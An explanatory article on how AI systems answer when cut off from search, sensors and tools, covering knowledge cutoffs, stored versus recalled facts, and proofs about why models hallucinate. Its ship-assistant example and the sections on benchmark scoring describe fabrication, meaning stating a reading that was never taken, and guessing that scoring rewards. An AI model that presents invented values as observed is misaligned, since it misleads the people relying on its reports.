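# How AI systems reason and fail when cut off from sensors, search and other outside sources

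## What an AI still has when it is cut off

An AI system is cut off when it can neither observe its surroundings nor look anything up. It still has what it learned in training, any text, images or readings it has already received, and its own computation. This condition is common. It applies to a chatbot with web search switched off, a robot whose camera has failed, and a coding assistant on a network that blocks outside traffic. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), a study of AI running on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), lists ships, remote infrastructure, disaster response, industry and defence among the settings where connections are intermittent, restricted or deliberately absent.

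People sometimes call this "sensory deprivation", after the experiments in which volunteers spent hours or days with almost nothing to see or hear. Here the phrase is only an analogy about information, and leaves open whether an AI system experiences anything. The analogy is imperfect because isolation interrupts a person's otherwise constant sensory input, whereas a language model starts out isolated. The model is a fixed set of numbers that turns text into more text, and engineers connect it to search engines, cameras and file readers afterwards.

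### Taking away the inputs

The definition of an agent in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an online AI textbook, helps specify what an AI loses when it is cut off. An agent is anything that couples perception, reasoning and action, from a thermostat to a team of robots. Its actions at any moment depend on its prior knowledge, current stimuli, past experience, goals and abilities (the basic actions it can carry out). Anything that doesn't affect one of these inputs cannot affect what the agent does. The agent also keeps a belief state, roughly its estimate of the current state of the world, which it updates as stimuli arrive.

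An AI agent that stops receiving stimuli can still draw on its knowledge, review its history, pursue its goals and act. But from then on, nothing that happens in the world can change its behaviour. If the next room warms by ten degrees and no trace of this reaches the agent, it will do exactly what it would have done had the room stayed cool. More intelligence doesn't remove this limit, although a better reasoner may make a better guess about how room temperatures tend to change.

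In practice an AI is never completely cut off, because someone is still asking it a question, and the textbook counts keyboard commands as stimuli. The question also carries information, as when "Who won yesterday's final?" implies that there was a final yesterday. But losing a connection usually also takes away some of the AI's abilities, since the connection that brings in search results also carries messages out.

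### Parameters, context and tools

A language model's prior knowledge is stored in its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using more specialised examples or rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

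After training, the parameters stay fixed until a developer trains the model again. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its parameters alone, and closed-book answering means answering without search, documents or other tools. A program cannot read facts from the parameters as it would read entries in a table, and a model may store a fact but fail to produce it when asked.

Context is everything the model has in front of it during one task: the user's request, any documents or images, the results of earlier tool calls, and usually a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context limit of a million tokens (fragments of words) for each model it compares. That is enough for several long novels, so an isolated assistant could have many manuals to consult. Context can also include facts that were not in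 the training data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which explains that the company suspended two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls. The suspension happened after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, and according to the prompt, the model knows of it "only from this notice".

Tools are outside functions that a model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a file reader. In the industry, an AI agent generally means a model with tools and surrounding software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Retrieval means fetching passages from a source, which need not be the internet, and putting them into the context before the model answers. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), from the organisation HelpMum Africa, describes a maternal-health assistant that runs on an Android phone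 and carries its own package of clinically validated material. On a handset with 6 GB of memory, it responded offline with a median delay of 14.3 seconds. The researchers tested it on 74 questions with and without retrieval. The retrieved material improved 11 answers, left 52 about as good as before and made four worse. The other seven got lower ratings for no clear reason. The gain was modest, but the example shows that a system cut off from the network can still retrieve material stored on the device.

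The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, so the model's knowledge was already two months old at release. A single date is also a simplification. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested which monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles each model predicted best. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from around 2019, even though their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. One cause is that new web crawls contain many old copies of pages. A model can also misstate its own cutoff. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date its developer gave.

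### Three ways of being cut off

An AI system may have no connection to outside sources when it starts a task, or it may lose its connection partway through. Even when the connection works, the system may lack an input the task requires, as when a user asks about a photograph without attaching it.

What a system still has depends on how it was cut off. A system that loses its link midway through a task still has its earlier readings, which are good evidence at first but become less reliable with time, and a half-finished plan that assumed more readings would come. A system that never had a link has neither. When an expected input is missing, the request contains a false statement, and the system has to contradict the user to answer correctly.

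It matters at least as much whether the system knows that a source is missing. "Knows" here means only that something in its context or training indicates that the source is missing, and that this can affect its behaviour.

| Situation | The system has a sign | The system has no clear sign |
|---|---|---|
| Never connected | Standing instructions state that search is off | A question about today's news arrives, with no word about tools or the date |
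| Lost the link during a task | A search returns an error | A search returns an old result that looks fresh |
| Expected input missing | A notice reports that the upload failed | The user writes "in this photo", and only text arrives |

The middle row shows the difference between signalled and unsignalled tool failure. An invented answer is most likely to pass for a real one in the right-hand column, though some of the failures there are easier to detect than others. If an old reading looks exactly like a new one, even a perfect reasoner can't tell them apart and can only keep in mind how often such tools fail. A missing photograph is easier to detect because the context contains no image, which the system could in principle notice whatever the user wrote. Anthropic asks for that check in the system prompt it published as *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026): "A prompt implying a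 file is present doesn't mean one is".

Developers can move a system from the right-hand column to the left by telling it that it is cut off. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the prompts it publishes are used in some chats with web search turned off. The Fable 5.1 prompt states the model's knowledge cutoff, the end of June 2026, and has a slot for the current date and time, so the model receives the start and end dates of the gap in its knowledge. An agent that relies on a list of its features may get no such warning. Anthropic notes that an administrator can disable web search even when the model supports it, and the request then fails.

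### Four kinds of question

An AI cut off from outside sources can still answer some questions. In *The Curious Language Model*, Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) sort questions by where the answer lies. A model can answer some from its own parameters, either at once or after written-out reasoning. Others require documents, a person who knows the answer, or an experiment nobody has run yet. The sorting depends on the model. One trained on plenty of medical data can list the symptoms of a heart disease from its parameters, while one without that data needs an outside source.

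That scheme is for choosing which source to consult. A system that can't consult anything needs to add time to it, because a stored answer that was right during training and has since gone out of date looks, from the inside, like any other stored answer. This gives four kinds of question:

- Answers that computation can derive from the question itself, as in arithmetic or logic. Isolation takes nothing away here.
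- Stable facts that training may have stored. The risk is that it didn't, or that recall fails.
- Facts that may have changed, or come into being, since the cutoff.
- Private or live facts that were never available to training, such as a password or a patient's temperature this minute.

Current systems treat widely known facts and news from after their training cutoffs differently, at least roughly. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, half on widely known matters and half on details from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, dates that were, to their knowledge, after the tested models' cutoffs. Every question had a "not enough information" option. Without search, five commercial models, mostly small, inexpensive and from 2024 and 2025, scored between 98.5% and 99.5% on the familiar half and declined to answer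 43% to 77% of the news questions.

When the models did answer a news question, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, well above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. Some of the events may have been foreseeable, and a list of options helps anyone who can rule out the implausible ones. The distinction between the kinds is therefore less sharp than it looks, because older knowledge sometimes lets a reasoner infer a newer fact.

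The models also relied on wording to sort the questions. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 familiar questions. The researchers also ran the models with search available and scored how well they acted on gaps in their knowledge, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two models that searched most selectively did worse on news questions without a cue, scoring 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 on those with one.

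### An assistant on a ship

Suppose an assistant runs on a computer aboard a ship. The satellite link is down, and the assistant's instructions include this fact. It has a clock but no connection to the ship's instruments. A crew member asks it whether 7,919 is prime, what the capital of Mongolia is, who holds a certain national office today, and how hot the engine room is.

An AI can work out that 7,919 is prime without any outside source. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 7,919 is just under 89. It is therefore enough to try the 23 primes from 2 to 83, and none of them divides 7,919. An ideal reasoner would say that 7,919 is prime without hedging, just as it would with internet access. A model may also remember the answer, since 7,919 is the thousandth prime and a natural place for a printed table to end, but it can check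 by division instead of relying on memory.

An AI can't calculate the name of Mongolia's capital, so it has to have "Ulaanbaatar" stored in its parameters. An ideal reasoner that recalls the name clearly should still answer plainly when cut off, because capitals seldom change and this one appears often in training text. But Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022, so a model whose training data ended in between would now give the wrong name and have good reason to be confident in it. Even with stable facts, the reasoner has to weigh how often they change against the time since its cutoff.

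An AI should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. In a prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated 30 October 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to give a dose of a child's over-the-counter medicine from memory when web search is unavailable, and to send the person to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. Many such doses are stable facts that a model could probably recall, so following the rule means withholding some correct answers to avoid a few dangerous ones. That seems right when the patient may be an infant, though it would be absurd to apply the same rule to questions about capital cities.

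When asked who holds the office, the assistant should name the last person it knows of, give the date of that information, and add that this may have changed. The Fable 5.1 prompt sets nearly the same rule, but also has the model point the user to web search, which doesn't help at sea. An ideal reasoner can do a bit better by using what it knows about the office. If the clock shows that a scheduled election has passed since the cutoff, it should be much less confident in the old name than if the holder is halfway through a fixed term.

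Willison reports that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current US president and took office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison attributes the denial to the model's knowledge cutoff combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the statement for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026.

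Today's engine-room temperature cannot have been in the assistant's training data, and the assistant cannot work it out from general knowledge. It should say that it has no reading and suggest checking the thermometer on the wall or asking the engineer on watch. It can add that engine rooms usually run hot, so long as it presents this as general knowledge. If it replies "41 degrees" as though it had looked, that is fabrication, which means presenting a value as obtained when no input or tool supplied it. It would still be fabrication if the thermometer happened to read 41. Many fabricated values will also be hallucinations, the field's term for false statements that a model presents as fact.

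If the assistant is connected to a temperature sensor in the engine room while the satellite link stays down, the temperature becomes the easiest of the four questions to answer, but who holds the office remains as uncertain as before. If the sensor fails at noon, the honest answer at one o'clock is to give the noon reading and say that it was taken at noon.

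## Facts stored in the model's parameters and how they are recalled

The ship's assistant can name Ulaanbaatar only if training stored the fact in its parameters (encoding) and the assistant retrieves it when the crew member asks (recall). Researchers have usually assumed that a wrong answer to a factual question means encoding failed. Studies from 2026 suggest that in the largest models, failed recall is the more common cause, at least for the kind of fact found in Wikipedia.

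### How next-word training stores a fact

In pre-training, a language model processes text token by token and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text is "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club", the model might divide its probability after "at the" among hundreds of venues. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Boardwalk" more probable after those words. This leaves only a slightly stronger tendency to continue certain text in a certain way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier research that locates this tendency in the feed-forward layers, one of the network's main components. According to that research, these layers behave somewhat like a lookup memory, in which a pattern in the preceding text is the key and the words that go with it are the value.

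A model may not be able to use a fact it has seen only a few times. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could produce the answer and whether it could confirm the answer when shown it. Every model learned to confirm answers before it learned to produce them. The ability to produce answers usually caught up with more passes, though in one small model it never fully did. When the researchers then continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off.

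Few updates therefore strengthen a fact that seldom appears in training text, and many later updates about other things can weaken it. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models, using stock-index prices as an example of heavily covered facts, basketball scores as moderately covered ones and lottery numbers as thinly covered ones. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

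### How much fits

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Li gives the example of an institution's founding year. If it could be any year between 1500 and 2025, specifying it takes about 9 bits, since nine yes-or-no choices can separate roughly 500 possibilities.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Researchers often measure this by training models on synthetic biographies. They draw each person's details at random, so they know exactly how much information the text holds. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a version with about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for about 294 million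 such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could only do well by memorising. Their figure doesn't necessarily conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's, because it covers anything a model has memorised, not just facts it can go on to use. A deployed model won't reach either limit with facts alone, since its parameters also have to hold grammar and skills.

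A limit on how much a model can store doesn't determine which facts it stores. Li investigated this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters produced about the same gain. Li attributes this to the frequency of facts on the web, which follows a power law. A few facts appear everywhere and a vast number appear almost nowhere, and larger models store more of the rare ones. Li also informally tested models on a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but gave false names for its challenges, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

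Newer models didn't do noticeably better on Li's questions than older models of the same size. If factual capacity had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter, accuracy at a constant size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A better small model for a phone or a ship's computer may therefore reason better without recalling more rare facts. But Li scored answers, and a model can fail to answer a question about a fact it has stored.

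### WikiProfile

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate the two kinds of failure. They chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts from the opening text of 10,000 pages and write questions about them, and they used web search to discard any fact with an ambiguous question. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking (text that a model generates before its answer) and eight times without, producing about 4.5 million answers.

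Two of the ten questions test encoding by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. One has the model finish the sentence, and the other replaces that sentence with a question. Four more test knowledge without the passage: a direct question, a reverse question, and a more conversational wording of each. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these. For the Oasis fact that Calderon and colleagues use as an illustration, an encoding prompt would be an article on the band that breaks off at "played their first gig at". The direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

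The grade for a question, g(q), is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers together, leaving out refusals and partly right answers. For a fact *f*, the formal tests are:

- A model **encodes** *f* if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding prompts.
- A model **knows** *f* if g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

Encoding prompts always run without thinking, so that the model cannot work out the answer. Knowledge questions run both with and without thinking, and the combined results sort the facts into five profiles. The last three columns show the percentage of facts in each profile.

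| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

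Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall between 25.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 33.7% (GPT-5) of them. With thinking, they still could not recall 11–12%. Most of their remaining errors therefore concerned facts they had stored.

The size of the gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on how the terms are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both the direct and reverse questions for about 65%. For a user who asks only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, the shortfall is therefore about 17% rather than 35%.

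Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model bigger improves storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly also rose, from about 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Recall therefore improved with size, but not enough to offset the larger number of stored facts that a model could fail to recall.

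### Rare facts and reversed questions

Page views give a rough measure of how rare a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of WikiProfile's pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% in the popular group and 63.3% in the rare one. So this model's difficulty with rare facts is mostly in recalling them. The gap in encoding was much larger in the smaller Gemma models, which fits the older view that small models lack the capacity to store rare facts.

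Reversed questions raise a different problem. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces it to the training objective. The model learns the probability of each token given only the tokens before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

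Training on a sentence that puts Oasis before the Boardwalk directly strengthens the association from Oasis to the Boardwalk, but not the reverse association. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model whose stored associations form a grid of numbers. In that model, training on forward facts alone fills in the part of the grid for forward questions and leaves the part for reverse questions at zero.

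In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions, however, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall one of them. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) state without qualification that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

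A model can answer a reversed question correctly in multiple-choice form without being able to recall the band from the club. When a question about the Boardwalk lists "Oasis" as an option, the model can start from Oasis and check whether the forward association leads to the Boardwalk. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined the internals of models that had learned to answer reversed questions. Its measurements fit the view that models store the two directions separately, and it found little sign of a single stored fact that could be recalled in both directions. The models succeeded only when training had explicitly made them predict the entity that came first. Reverse recall in WikiProfile may be as high as it is because many of its facts also appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order.

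### How intermediate text can cue a memory

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

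This seems odd, because there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations: thinking might make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up by luck; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model reach the stored fact itself. The first explanation doesn't fit the models trained to think, since thinking made them right more consistently across the eight attempts. It may well fit Gemma 3, which was only instructed to reason step by step and became less consistent. The difference between encoded and unencoded facts favours the third explanation but doesn't rule out the second, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

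Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested how thinking could help a model recall a stored fact. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of 1,000 factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Some of the benefit of thinking therefore comes from the extra computation of processing more tokens, regardless of their content. But filler never matched real thinking, and on the first set, adding more filler beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

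The rest of the improvement comes from the content of the thinking. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then gave the model the facts from that list, except the one that revealed the answer, and switched thinking off. It again answered Birendra. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

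This works because whatever a model writes becomes part of its context and affects every token that follows. A list of nine kings resembles the text from which the model learned about the tenth much more closely than a bare question about him does. WikiProfile's encoding prompts rely on the same effect, but the researchers supply the surrounding text, whereas a cut-off model can write some of it itself.

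A model's thinking can also introduce false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in each stretch of thinking. On the first question set, 41.4% of answers were right when all those facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These raw gaps overstate the effect because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy on the first set from 27.9% to 31.3%. An isolated system can't filter its attempts this way, because the fact-checking required web search.

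Thinking harder doesn't always help. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the models became no better at producing prices, scores and lottery numbers. WikiProfile compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort, and most of any benefit may come from the first bit of thinking. The type of fact may also matter, because a model can list kings in order to reach the one it needs, but no similar list leads to a basketball score.

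### Guesses that look like memories

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact or inferred it. A model that never stored the venue of Oasis's first gig could still infer "the Boardwalk" if it had stored that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. WikiProfile would class this as inference without encoding. This profile was rare, at 3.2% of facts for GPT-5-mini and about 1% or less for the other models, and some of those cases may be stored facts that the encoding prompts missed.

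The same kind of guess could also affect the other profiles. A Wikipedia passage of around a hundred words contains plenty of clues, so a model might infer the answer and be counted as having encoded the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that were hard to guess from the passage, but for models whose parameters and training data are secret, they could judge only from behaviour. The 95–98% figure is therefore better read as the share of facts that a model can produce with strong prompting.

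Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to separate memory from guesswork. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let each model continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But a first token is also a hint, so anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. In four of the models, they therefore compared the correct start with a wrong one, such as "L" for London, that led to the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. If the token were only a hint, the models should have continued both with equal confidence. They were more confident after the correct start in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is good evidence of some stored knowledge, but the margin is modest, and much of the improvement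 could still come from guessing. The model tested could not use this preference to find the answer alone, because it was usually even more confident in its own wrong start.

Other tests find less hidden knowledge. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models recognised the right answer in 37.8% of the cases where they had failed to recall it. This figure isn't directly comparable with WikiProfile's, because recognising an answer is a different test from completing a Wikipedia passage. It does suggest that "stored but not recalled" shouldn't be the default explanation for a wrong answer.

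Wikipedia is also a favourable place to look for stored facts, since even its least-viewed pages are about subjects that somebody thought worth an article. Li's hardest questions are about much more obscure subjects. They ask for the field of a computer scientist whose work has 10 to 50 citations, along with one real paper, system, affiliation or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer these reliably. Some of its failures may be failures of recall, but probably not most. Questions to an isolated assistant about little-known local details are more like these than like WikiProfile's, and the model may not have stored the answers at all.

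If a model has stored a fact, developers can make it easier to recall before the system goes offline. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering factual questions correctly without thinking first. They then tested the models on facts that had not appeared in this training. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the average relative gain across three models and three question sets was about 27%. The original models could usually produce the same answers if allowed 256 attempts, so the training had mostly turned unlikely correct answers into the most likely ones. This kind of training can only reinforce a correct answer that the model sometimes gives, and it made almost no difference on SimpleQA, a harder set where the models had started at about 4% to 5%.

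## Guessing and declining when nothing can be looked up

An isolated model can still write something that looks like an answer when it never stored a fact or fails to recall it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

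The model could have declined each time. According to Kalai and colleagues, it guessed instead because pre-training makes some factual errors unavoidable and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### Why pre-training leaves false answers

Kalai and colleagues start with sorting plausible statements into true and false, a task that sounds easier than writing. Half the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. We can use any language model to sort them by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejecting the rest.

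Every mistake the sorter makes corresponds to something the model gets wrong when it writes. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model was giving that statement more than 1/|E| of its probability, so it will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects a true statement, the model has given too little probability to the truth, and the missing probability has to go somewhere. Little of it can go to other true statements that the sorter rejects, since there are few of them and each gets 1/|E| at most. Most of it therefore goes to false ones. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

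err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the sorter's error rate, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the pile. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. Pre-training keeps δ small because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text.

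Birthdays are a good test case because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If a person never appeared in the training text, no method of sorting right dates from wrong ones can do better than chance. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is tiny. A calibrated model must therefore get such birthdays wrong.

This floor depends on how many of the people a model has to write about were missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has been through pre-training only) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The one-off facts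 are used to estimate how many others the data missed, so the model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once and still get that many wrong.

In full, the bound holds with at least 99% probability and reads

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of one-off facts, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections take off about two percentage points and the floor is 18%. With only a million examples it falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the floor, so the bound isn't far from the best possible.

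The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the facts follow no pattern. Errors in the data or failures to recall stored facts would make things worse. Patterns would help, because a model could infer some facts it never stored.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, while declining earns none. A model that always guesses when it doesn't know will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines, and developers who choose between models by score will pick the one that guesses.

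"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The other, WildBench, uses a model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its scale may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and declining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

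p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > k/(1 + k). To make the break-even point equal to some chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 when the penalty is 3.

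Researchers had penalized wrong answers before. Kalai and colleagues add that each question's instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that mainstream tests, including programming tests, should adopt this practice. The same model can then do best at every threshold by declining whenever its confidence is too low. Models can't adjust to a hidden penalty, so one that declines often scores higher under some penalties and one that rarely declines scores higher under others.

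This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't test it by training one model under both kinds of grading. The mathematics of the scoring rule is beyond dispute, but it is an empirical question how much of today's guessing comes from benchmark scores and how much from other parts of post-training.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024 Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the one-off bound under the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and several other researchers have called hallucination inevitable. The 2025 paper limits that claim to base models. Its counterexample is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates, and although it isn't calibrated in the sense the bound requires, that wouldn't matter to its users.

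Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements that were not in the training data. A model can hallucinate only if it innovates, since they treat everything in the training data as true. They prove that a model that innovates also almost certainly hallucinates.

Suppose at most *K* statements are true, |U| statements are missing from the training data, and the training data give no reason to think any missing statement is more likely to be true than another. Then each missing statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, so any one the model produces is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. With a million true statements and a billion missing ones, that probability is at least 99.9%.

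Their results also show that, in the same example, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones, or hallucinations. A larger training set doesn't remove this problem for a model that continues to innovate. A model can spread its probability over many new statements, nearly all of them false, or concentrate it on a few, which it has no good way of choosing.

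The bound assumes that all missing statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but plainly wrong for arithmetic. The ship's assistant could add two long numbers that nobody has added before and have a good chance of being right, even though the sum isn't in its training data. Das and Srivastava allow some missing statements to be up to *r* times more likely than average to be true, which changes the 1 − K/|U| above to 1 − rK/|U|. But for statements that a model can derive, *r* is so large that the bound no longer rules anything out. Their definition of truth is also odd, because a statement counts as a fact only if it could occur in the source of the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" when it writes a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain.

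They tested the link with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained these models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then had people and four larger models judge whether the generated text could be a review. Models that produced more new text also produced more text that failed this check. This is weak evidence about current language models, which can do far more than recombine fragments of sentences.

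Das and Srivastava don't discuss declining, but their framework allows for it. If "I don't know" occurs in the training data, a model that writes only statements it has seen, and otherwise says it doesn't know, never innovates. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A model that must always say something new about facts it can't infer or check will sometimes be wrong, but neither proof requires a model to answer. A model that declines too readily, however, becomes useless.

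### How a model might detect its own ignorance

To decline at the right times, an isolated system needs a way to recognize unreliable answers without consulting a source. The simplest sign is disagreement between repeated answers to the same question. A model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, whereas a model asked repeatedly for Einstein's would probably give the same date each time. Kalai and colleagues list several studies that use such disagreement to detect hallucinations.

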